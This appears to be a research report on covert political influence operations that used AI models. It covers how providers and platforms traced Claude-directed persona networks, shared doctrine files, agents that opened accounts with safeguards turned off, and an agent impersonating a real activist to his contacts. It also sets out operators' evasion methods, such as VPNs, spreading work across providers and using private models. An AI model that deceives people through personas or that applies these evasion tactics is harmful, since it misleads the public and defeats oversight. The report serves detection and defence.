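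The website itself contained clues. An article on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Germans did call that government the traffic-light coalition, but an English or German author would be unlikely to use the Slavic word. Another article was copied from the Migration Policy Institute, where Kate Hooper was one of its authors, but the website's version carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

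*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that all 34 copied articles in OpenAI's sample of 36 had the wrong authors, but OpenAI said only that some did. Copied articles alone wouldn't prove that the site was part of an influence operation, since many websites copy articles to attract advertising.

Outsiders could check other parts of the story without ChatGPT's records. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had no association with it. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts were also listed but had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied being a partner.

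Meta investigated after receiving information from OpenAI and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. They had also created videos of invented analysts speaking to the camera and uploaded fake papers by invented authors to real academic websites.

The institute denies the accusations. It told The Jerusalem Post that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and gives full credit for the work in its library. It has also argued that other people's use of its publications does not show coordination or a common purpose. That objection is reasonable in general, since real supporters might promote a ranking that flatters Russia, but it doesn't explain why the institute's own Substack account posted replies that the users in Russia had generated.

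Meta said the operators created the institute. OpenAI was more cautious because it had found signs that a handful of real people in Israel might have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how those people were connected to the users in Russia. Neither company named a Russian organisation or government agency as the sponsor.

### Clues that anyone can check

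Any user could see some of the evidence in these cases. Facebook can show which countries a page's managers are in and what the page used to be called. Some of No Bell's pages listed managers in Russia and Ukraine. A page called Kenya Watchtower was originally named Farmtown5, and OpenAI inferred that the operator had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. A bought page may therefore predate the operation using it, and an investigator who traces its origins could identify the seller rather than the operator.

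Name changes are more revealing when several happen together, because unrelated page owners would seldom rename their pages at the same moment. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network revived dormant pages and renamed them simultaneously, just before launching its campaign.

An accurate location label can mislead anyone looking for a network's operator, because the person managing the page may be a freelancer in another country. Meta linked one network in France and Spain to freelancers who were probably working for Russians, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* discusses Russia's use of freelance page managers who did not know whom they were working for. Freelancers might also explain why No Bell's pages, which published attacks on Ukraine, showed Ukrainian locations.

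X's country labels can support an existing suspicion. Darren Linvill and his colleagues at Clemson had long suspected that some supposedly British accounts posting about Scottish independence were Iranian. Huo (2025) reported that when Linvill checked one, the label showed it had connected through X's Iranian Android app. An Iranian living in Glasgow might have the same label, but here it agreed with evidence the researchers already had.

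A country label that matches the persona's story is less informative, because operators try to produce a match. The Iranian network posing as Americans connected only through US and Canadian proxy or hosting services, which relay traffic and hide its origin. A label based on those connections would have supported the false story.

The labels can also be wrong. Fortune noted that the account of Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, appeared to be based in Japan. X's head of product blamed an old method of estimating locations, according to Social Media Today. Screenshots of labels are even less reliable. Axios reported that the US Department of Homeland Security denied a rumour that its account was run from Israel, and pointed out that such images are easy to forge.

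Even an accurate label placing an account abroad is not evidence that a foreign government is involved. Fortune found no evidence that the right-wing American accounts newly revealed to be abroad were linked to any government.

### How companies pass leads to one another

In three of the four cases, one company's lead helped another. Microsoft published its findings on STORM-2035, so OpenAI and everyone else could use them. In No Bell and the Burke case, one company privately told another where to look, which gives the operator less warning than publishing does. Companies also share with governments. OpenAI passed information about STORM-2035 to government, election campaigns and other firms, and a Meta spokesperson told Axios that it had informed US law enforcement about the network posing as Americans.

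Meta also publishes threat indicators, such as an operation's web addresses, in a public GitHub repository. For scams, it uses standing programmes in which companies share suspicious accounts and web addresses. In one case, a set of advertising accounts from such a programme led Meta to more than 10,000 accounts, pages and other items on Facebook. Shared lists save other investigators from starting again, though operators can read the public ones and replace whatever is on them.

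If one company shares its attribution, a second company accepts it and journalists report both, a reader may count three confirmations when only one investigation has looked at the evidence. Meta's work on the Burke Institute added evidence because Meta had its own records of accounts and advertising payments. The experts' denials were more independent still because they didn't depend on either company's data.

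Brandt argues that AI companies should report foreign influence activity as routinely as social media companies do. Regular reports would give academics and journalists leads to follow, allow other companies to act, and leave a public record.

### What outside researchers can still obtain

Researchers can still map large networks from public posts. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026) identified 45 Romanian-language pages with more than 17.5 million combined followers. The pages mixed nostalgic posts with sensational headlines and used shortened links to send readers to fringe news websites. The Iranian network that the Clemson researchers studied had produced about 250,000 messages since late 2021 and received over a million reposts.

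Such work depends on collecting posts in bulk, which has become harder. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many journalists and researchers used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is available only to researchers whose applications are approved. X's country labels partly offset these losses, but they are more useful for checking individual accounts than for searching millions of posts for coordination.

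European law has moved in the other direction. Since October 2025, rules under the EU's Digital Services Act have allowed approved researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. This could in principle give outsiders some of the evidence that only platforms have held. But platforms can ask regulators to amend a request if it would endanger their security or confidential information, and they are likely to object on these grounds to requests for the login and device records most useful for linking accounts. The rules also offer little help in studying a network such as No Bell, whose audience was in Africa.

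## What changes when AI runs the accounts as well as writing for them?

In most cases so far, a person copied text out of a chatbot and decided which account would post it, and when. That is easy with six accounts but takes a staff with several hundred, so some operators have begun to hand those decisions to a model or to software that a model wrote. The accounts can then behave more like separate people. But to make decisions for a hundred personas, a model needs information about who they are and what the operator wants, and that information can expose the whole network.

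### How the 2025 orchestrator worked

The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. According to Anthropic, Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on the client's political aims. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

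The option to ignore a post makes an account more lifelike, because people scroll past most of what they see, whereas a simple bot may react to every post that contains a certain word. The stored persona records helped with consistency. Software Plaza reported that the records tracked each persona's evolving political stance, and that Claude kept the personas consistent across platforms and languages. People working in shifts would struggle to do this for a hundred personas.

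The operator wanted the personas to last rather than go viral. The Hacker News reported that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and promoted moderate political views that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. "Engaged with" may mean only that a persona liked or answered someone's post, so the figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds.

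This design lets an AI provider see much more. If a model only writes posts, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together. An orchestrator's requests contain the personas and the choice it made for each. If 100 personas each considered 50 posts a day, the provider would receive 5,000 similar requests daily, including those where the persona ignored the post, from which a platform would learn little.

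The whole network also depends on one AI service. When Anthropic banned the operator, all the personas lost the model that had been making their decisions. Unless the operator quickly switched to another model, a platform could have noticed a hundred apparently unrelated accounts going inactive at the same time.

A single decision-maker can also make personas' choices too similar. Suppose two personas each see the same 200 posts about an election and engage with 20 of them. If they chose at random, they would share about two posts, an unweighted similarity of 0.1. If the orchestrator instead picked each persona's 20 at random from the 40 posts it rated as useful to the client, they would share about ten, a similarity of 0.5. The operator could reduce the overlap by showing each persona different posts. The higher figure is also weak evidence on its own, because two genuine supporters of one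 candidate might well favour the same 40 posts.

Software Plaza reported that the service contained at least four sub-operations. Anthropic could see that they had the same operator, but a platform that compared the personas' behaviour might have found four small networks with no apparent connection, because personas working for different clients would have had few targets in common.

### The persona networks in Anthropic's September 2026 report

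Anthropic published nine more case studies of influence operations on 10 September 2026, a release that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covered. Five of the nine involved groups of fake accounts posing as independent voices:

| Operator | Accounts | Main use of Claude | How Anthropic found it | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | 70 X accounts matched to about 70 fake news sites, and over 250 commenting accounts | Writing and rewriting articles | Continuing investigations into the region | Two |
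| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 on X, aimed at Malaysia | Building and running the platform | Internal detections | Two |
| One user, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 posing as influencers | Writing briefings, reports and UN testimony | Internal investigations | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | No total given | Running a shared agent | Internal investigations | Two |
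| One user in Kenya | No total given | Writing tweets in batches of 50 | A tip from OpenAI | One |

Anthropic did not explain what its internal detections picked up, probably for the same reason that platforms don't disclose theirs. In most of these networks, Claude supplied text or code and ordinary software did the repetitive work. Those networks were less automated than the 2025 case, where the model chose each account's next action.

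The French agency's network shows that good writing does little to hide an operation if the operator is careless elsewhere. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. But the agency registered the web domains within ten weeks, and most of the commenting accounts were created during the same period, in June and July 2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Genuine news sites sometimes do this when they take a story from the same news agency, so the timing would have been weaker evidence than the shared hosting.

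Anthropic suspected that the agency had one or more customers with a stake in that conflict, but it couldn't confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government was directing the work.

The Malaysian platform used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The user once requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not check the operator's figures.

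The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the dashboards. When an operator builds software this way instead of asking a model to make every decision, the provider can see the design as it is being built, but the finished software can keep running after the provider closes the account. The operator would need a new provider for any part that still relies on a model, such as the one that rewrote news articles for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse.

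### When the common source is a file

In several of these operations, users had moved their instructions from individual prompts to files that the model read at the start of each session. Anthropic found files of political doctrine that users had loaded almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. It noted that people producing content for the same operation no longer needed to coordinate with, or even know, one another.

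The MEK case comes closest to AI running the accounts. Its users worked through the same AI agent, Viktor, though they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Each workspace had long-term memory files containing banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. At least four of the users worked for the official media outlets of the MEK's political wing.

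The agent also impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. This wasn't a persona, because the man exists, but an agent that can imitate a real person to his own acquaintances could presumably play an invented one. People still supervised the work, and a committee approved content. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but couldn't verify its extent.

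Staff who share a file don't need to send each other instructions, but the file gives the provider a way to link their accounts. A provider can match a long file across customers as easily as an outside researcher can match a copied post. In both cases, the match is stronger evidence of a link when the text is distinctive. A shared unpublished plan is therefore better evidence than a shared public prompt template, which thousands of strangers may download.

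In the Emirati case, the user gave Claude a character called Deadshot, with a master file describing an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file also pointed to the probable sponsor, because it named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. An internal report called the influencer network's independence its "greatest strategic asset", but accounts on X looked less independent on 4 June 2026, when they posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists.

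A fixed request format can link accounts, just as a shared file can. One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. His program always asked for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Spreading the work over 29 accounts made each one look less busy, but 29 unrelated users would be unlikely to request exactly those quantities. A second program scheduled his YouTube videos long in advance, so the channels could keep publishing with little attention from him.

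### Agents that open their own accounts

Operators can also use open-weight models instead of hosted ones. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from Chinese open-weight models. US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of these agents had opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. They said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

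The officials spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the subject. They described the campaigns as crude, and investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian ones to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of the article, doesn't explain how investigators traced the campaigns or knew that AI agents had opened the accounts.

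The best-supported case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, because one of its founders, Maor Sellek, spoke on the record. He confirmed that agents using a DeepSeek model had run accounts that commented on Israeli politics, but said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse such models. The accounts posted both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but a company trying to attract attention or stir up an argument might do the same.

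A US security official said that the agents had created thousands of accounts. But according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the *NYT* report, Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to the agents, and that only about 1,000 worked. If he is right, people arranged the supply of accounts, the step that is supposed to make these campaigns new, and the seller may have a record of the buyer.

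The agents had considerable freedom once they had the accounts. In ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report, Sellek says the model chose the topics and wording without direct human involvement. This is the only case in which a named source confirms this much autonomy, but Sellek said the comments hadn't been very successful at boosting engagement, and Meta said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts on its services. Sellek also conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment.

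The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* describes the second Israeli campaign, from Meta's August report, as a commercial operation. It appears to be the network of more than 1,200 accounts that targeted audiences in Africa, Europe and elsewhere. Its operators called their method "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were pages and accounts posing as news outlets, religious groups and activists, and the "children" were automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments on the mothers' posts.

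Each of those comments might pass for a real reader's, but the child accounts kept commenting on the same few accounts. A coordination graph based on reply targets could therefore link them without any analysis of the text. Meta said the operators connected their software to an AI platform's programming interface. If another company hosted that platform, it could have seen the requests, which no outside provider could do if the operators ran the model on their own machines.

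### Two descriptions of an Iranian network

The Iranian campaign in the Times article is very probably the network of 35 accounts that Meta had disclosed three weeks earlier. The Times of Israel says it was the campaign Axios had already reported. Both the Times and Meta described accounts posing as Americans in big cities that tagged journalists and politicians and shared anti-Republican memes. The Times reported nearly 80,000 followers, and Meta counted about 79,400.

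The sources differ on who ran the accounts. The Times reported that AI agents opened and ran them. Meta's case study described operators who had used AI to generate some of their content, and did not mention agents. Elsewhere in the report, Meta said it hadn't yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale". Axios described the tactics as not especially novel.

Part of the difference may come from a shortened quotation. The Times cited Meta's remark that AI was now part of systems that could produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but left out the end of the sentence, "per unit of output". An operation can need very little human work for each comment and still have people choosing targets, buying accounts and checking results. Meta also used the Israeli commenting network as its example of this trend, not the Iranian one.

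Both descriptions could still be true. Meta sees logins and activity, which may not reveal whether a person or an agent is operating the account, and US intelligence may have had information from the Iranian side. The officials may also have been generalising about several campaigns, some more automated than others. Hundreds of agents seems a lot for 35 accounts, though the network may have had more accounts outside Meta's services. For now, the claim that agents ran the Iranian network rests on unnamed sources, and later articles in other newspapers repeat the Times without independently confirming it.

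The network's large following is also weak evidence that its personas were convincing. Meta said the personas managed meme accounts, and Axios reported that the followers were on those accounts. Someone could follow a meme account for its jokes about Republicans without looking at who ran it. The operators messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but none of these attempts succeeded.

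Other evidence also suggests that agent-run networks were still unusual. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks online manipulation, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company concluded that operators weren't widely using agents to create new ones. These figures cover only the accounts the company recognised, so they would miss agents that passed for real users.

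AI's ability to run campaigns was also limited. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test in which Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, did better than earlier models on two simulated campaigns but needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. The finished model refused both tasks from the start, so these results must come from a version without the full safety training. Newer models may well need less direction.

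### Coordination that nobody scripted

An operator could let the personas work out how to help one another. If no one tells them what to share or when, there may be no schedule or list of targets for an investigator to find. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave in this situation on a simulated platform resembling X.

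The experiment used 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, which had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half leaned against it. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw recommended posts and could write, comment, repost or follow.

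The researchers compared three arrangements, running each three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third and most organised, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three ideas, which a separate orchestrator combined into five shared strategies.

| Average result | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
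|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that were of one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of the meaning of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of which posts they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Density is the share of possible links that existed. Ten agents can form 90 links if a comment or repost in each direction counts separately, so a density of 0.74 means about 67 existed. The similarity of reposts is calculated in nearly the same way as a coordination graph.

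Agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that planned together. Judging by the logs, they seem to have done this by imitation. One agent reposted a message because several teammates already had, and another repeated a point that had done well in earlier rounds. The groups that planned together came up with tactics that human-run operations also use, such as boosting successful posts and agreeing on key phrases.

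It is less clear how much of this was unscripted. Orlando and colleagues write that no agent received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as including "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents that knew only their goal are therefore the better test of whether coordination arises without instructions.

Even those agents left an obvious pattern. Fellow campaign members made up about 18% of the other agents (nine of 49) but received 82% of the campaign agents' reposts. The campaign agents' posts were also much more alike than those of ordinary agents, and a shared model can't explain the difference because every agent used the same one. A common goal was enough to produce these patterns, even without a list of accounts to support.

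More coordination brought the campaign more attention. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75 times when the campaign agents knew only their goal, and 1.19 times when they planned together. But the number of comments hardly changed, and the audience became no more diverse. Planning together also raised the similarity of reposts from 0.28 to 0.35, which gives investigators a stronger signal.

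The comparison with ordinary agents probably makes detection look easier than it is. Those agents came from two opposing political camps, so two of them picked at random would often disagree. Genuine supporters of the same candidate would be harder to distinguish from the campaign because they too repost one another and make similar points. The researchers also knew which ten agents belonged to the campaign and measured how much that group differed from the rest, without running a detector.

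Ten accounts in 50 is also a far larger share than an investigator would usually face. Iannucci and colleagues give a formula for detecting a group with one signal. Under that formula, detecting ten members among 50 accounts requires an average score of about 0.8 per pair, or a typical p-value of about 0.17. Detecting the same ten among 100,000 accounts requires a score of about 35, or a typical p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Few natural resemblances are that strong, though an obscure hashtag that nobody else used would narrow the search a lot.

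## How do operators hide the common source and adapt after removal?

Personas that work together need a common source, which operators can only try to hide. Public reports describe five main methods: disguising where they connect from, keeping their accounts separate, dividing the work among several AI models, running a model privately, and putting a front organisation between themselves and the audience. Each method hides something from one observer that another can often still see.

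### Disguised locations

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so operators there have to disguise their location to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says the Russians who promoted the International Burke Institute used virtual private networks (VPNs), as did the Chinese team that posed as Americans worried about data centres. A VPN hides a customer's internet address from the AI provider and from any platform the customer visits through it. The VPN company can see where the customer connects from, but encryption normally stops it from reading the prompts. The AI provider and the VPN company would therefore need each other's records to match a persona to a real location.

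Operators also have to disguise their location on every service they use. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that invented journalists, hid its location with virtual private networks, but the social media accounts of at least one of its journalists still appeared to be based in Iran. Occasional lapses are hard to avoid in a large network. If 30 personas each logged in once a day, and staff forgot the disguise once in every thousand logins, the platform would record a real IP address about 11 times a year.

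### Keeping accounts apart

The Facebook plan that called for backup accounts and separate handling came from the Chinese team that ran the data-centre personas, in a campaign OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon. The team probably worked for provincial governments in China. In work reports that ChatGPT edited, the team analysed Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags, advertising, recommendations and reporting tools so that it could anticipate enforcement and make its accounts last.

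Handling the accounts separately mainly makes it harder for the platform to notice shared logins or devices. It does little to hide public behaviour. The team also wanted its personas to amplify one another, and accounts that keep doing this form a cluster whatever connections they use. The plan called for Facebook advertising too, and a platform might be able to link the separated accounts through their payment details. OpenAI could read the plan itself, so it didn't need any of these clues.

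OpenAI's published examples come from X, so it's unclear whether the Facebook plan worked. The team asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid to guarantee future supply, and based them on a regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts that were probably fake posted the material with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. Linking to real journalism avoids drawing attention to a suspicious website. But few people post about capacity auctions, so a coordination graph would give heavy weight to a hashtag or article that several accounts shared. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

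The team also targeted Chinese people living abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, whom another Chinese operation had harassed.

### Dividing the work among models

The user behind No Bell, the probably Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites, also used Google's model, Gemini. OpenAI reported that the user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and, on another occasion, to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The altered picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Google may have seen only an image request, and Facebook only a new banner, but OpenAI saw more because the same user had also asked ChatGPT for the propaganda.

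Using several providers hides the volume of an operation better than it hides revealing documents. Suppose an operator divides its requests evenly among three providers. Each sees only a third of the posts, which may not look like bulk production. But if the operator also has a model edit one status report a month and picks the provider at random each time, the chance that a given provider sees at least one report within a year is

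1 − (2 ÷ 3)¹² ≈ 0.99

One report may be enough to expose the whole operation. All three providers would probably see such a report, though each might need the others' help to find the remaining accounts.

### Private models and China's "cyber special operations"

Operators can hide their prompts from every AI provider by running an open-weight model privately, as officials say the creators of the 2026 agent campaigns did. Platforms and readers still see the posts. One of the most detailed accounts of an operation that reportedly used private models comes from an AI provider, though.

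In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. Teams in the province had supposedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm which models they had used.

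The campaign against Sanae Takaichi offers the best check on these reports because OpenAI had the plan, a progress report and some of the posts. The user wanted to discredit her after she criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts. One involved using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help, but the status report that the user later asked it to polish followed most of the same plan:

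| Part of the plan | In the status report? | Public examples that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Tweets and memes |
| Criticism of her stance on immigration | Yes | None |
| Anger about the cost of living | Yes | None |
| Accusations of far-right links | Yes | Memes on Blogspot and Pixiv, an art-sharing site |
| Anger about US tariffs | Yes | Memes about Japanese agriculture |
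| Praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia | No | None |

According to the report, the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. The report did name the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag, which was so rare that investigators found the campaign's posts by searching for it. Many of the accounts were created in late October 2025.

Hardly anyone saw these posts. By 28 November, no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. Quick removals may partly explain this. By the user's count, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days, even though the platforms couldn't see the prompts. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts the campaign had in total, so the share that survived is unknown.

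One X account linked the campaign to earlier harassment. In January 2025, it posted nine replies to a tweet by Teacher Li, insulting him and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it posted six tweets against Takaichi, five of them with the hashtag. An operator who reuses an old account doesn't have to create a new one, but anyone can see the account's earlier posts.

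OpenAI matched other reports to older public material. In one, the user mentioned a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to the pro-China network Spamouflage. In another, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Journalists had reported that hoax in 2023, so the user could have learned about it from the news. The Takaichi hashtag is better evidence of inside knowledge because it was new and almost nobody had used it.

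The user also claimed that teams had created Bluesky accounts posing as dissidents. OpenAI found five that impersonated one critic, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Five unconnected people would be very unlikely to choose the same day, so the accounts very probably had a common source, but the date doesn't identify that source.

Some of the tactics used platforms' enforcement against genuine users. The teams claimed to have provoked Hui into arguments on X and then reported the replies thousands of times. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the reports were the reason. The user also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged US county court documents to try to get a platform to remove content.

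The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Staff have little reason to invent such a poor result for their superiors, so the figure is probably more reliable than their boasts. Even those posts may not have reached many real people, because an operation with thousands of accounts can produce 300 shares itself.

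It's unclear why the user edited these reports with ChatGPT when colleagues had private models. The user may have thought ChatGPT wrote better. If a colleague had edited the same reports on a private model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find, and investigators might never have known which hashtag to search for.

### Dark Clark: a front with real employees

A front organisation looks independent, but an operator secretly controls it. Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI rated Category Five in October 2026, ran one called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study subjects such as relations between India and Latin America. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used a persona called Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers, who interviewed regional experts and wrote reports.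 OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the employees didn't know they were working for Russians.

This arrangement defeats many of the methods that expose fake accounts. The researchers were real people who could use their own devices and internet connections, so a platform that examined them would have found nothing false. AI-writing detectors would also have been little help, because OpenAI mostly didn't see the operators using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the payments to the researchers may have left bank records, and the researchers had the messages Mia Clark sent them.

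The International Burke Institute was easier to check because it borrowed experts' names instead of hiring researchers. Its website also had a suspicious history. Archived copies go back to February 2025, but Fortune (2026) found that the site had published nothing before October. OpenAI's sample included articles dated September, so either the archive missed them or the site backdated them.

Dark Clark also deceived institutions it didn't control. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Peru. They said they asked schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools apparently agreed and sent photographs. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place, which is better evidence than the operators' account.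 A Polish news report followed, and KJZZ reported that the Polish story led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera.

By then, real teachers, journalists and politicians were spreading the story, so a platform had no persona network to remove. An investigator could still have traced the story back to the email and asked the education authority whether it had sent that email.

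During anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operation spread a fake recording of a state water company employee. According to 24 Chasa, the supposed employee said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to issue a denial. The denial doesn't show how many Bolivians believed the rumour.

OpenAI didn't name a Russian agency behind Dark Clark, but it noted that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is a network with roots in the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and Lautman writes that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken it over. These questions are weak evidence of who was in charge, because people may also research a rival, a client or an organisation in the news.

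### Bogus Bylines: borrowing a newspaper's reputation

Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to get articles into publications that already had readers. According to CNA, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026, most of them about the US-Iran conflict. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft and an outlet's submission rules, asked it to suggest edits, and then had it write an email to the editor.

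An editor who received one of these emails saw only a competent article and a plausible biography. One article reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a local US newspaper, through an organisation called PeaceVoice. The publisher didn't check who the author was because PeaceVoice had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice later tightened its policy on AI, but checking authors' identities would be more useful, because an AI policy would do little to stop an invented author who submitted an article written without AI.

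OpenAI could see operators asking in Persian for English articles by supposed Westerners. It could also see them asking for batches of social media comments about the conflict, some posing as readers' reactions to the articles. These comments got little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, and the operation's articles often got few reactions too. Even so, OpenAI found that the campaigns it examined generally reached a wider audience by placing stories in established media than by relying on fake accounts.

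Reports differ on who was responsible. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* blames agents of the Iranian regime. But according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI couldn't establish whether the operators were connected to the government and thought the activity looked like the work of a company for hire.

At least one of the names may have outlasted an earlier takedown. Iran Journal reported that "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name is common, so the match alone doesn't prove that the same operator was behind both, but removing a persona's Facebook account wouldn't stop its operator from emailing editors under the same name.

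### What does removal achieve?

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 appeared to respond differently. When OpenAI blocked A2Z's access to its models, the A2Z social media accounts that OpenAI knew about stopped posting. Stop News, a Russian operation that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, came back.

The ban on A2Z looked more successful until 2025, when OpenAI linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, a commercial service in which Claude directed more than 100 political personas. The earlier silence showed only that the actor had stopped using the accounts OpenAI was watching. The actor kept operating after OpenAI's ban, but it isn't clear whether it switched to Claude because of the ban or was already using both companies' models.

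Stop News was easier to recognise because it kept the names of its fake news outlets. It had once made unusually heavy use of AI images, but OpenAI found that it now rarely asked ChatGPT for any. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign online interference, also saw a sharp fall in the operation's use of AI images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. This suggests that the operators responded to the publicity, though they may also have moved image generation elsewhere.

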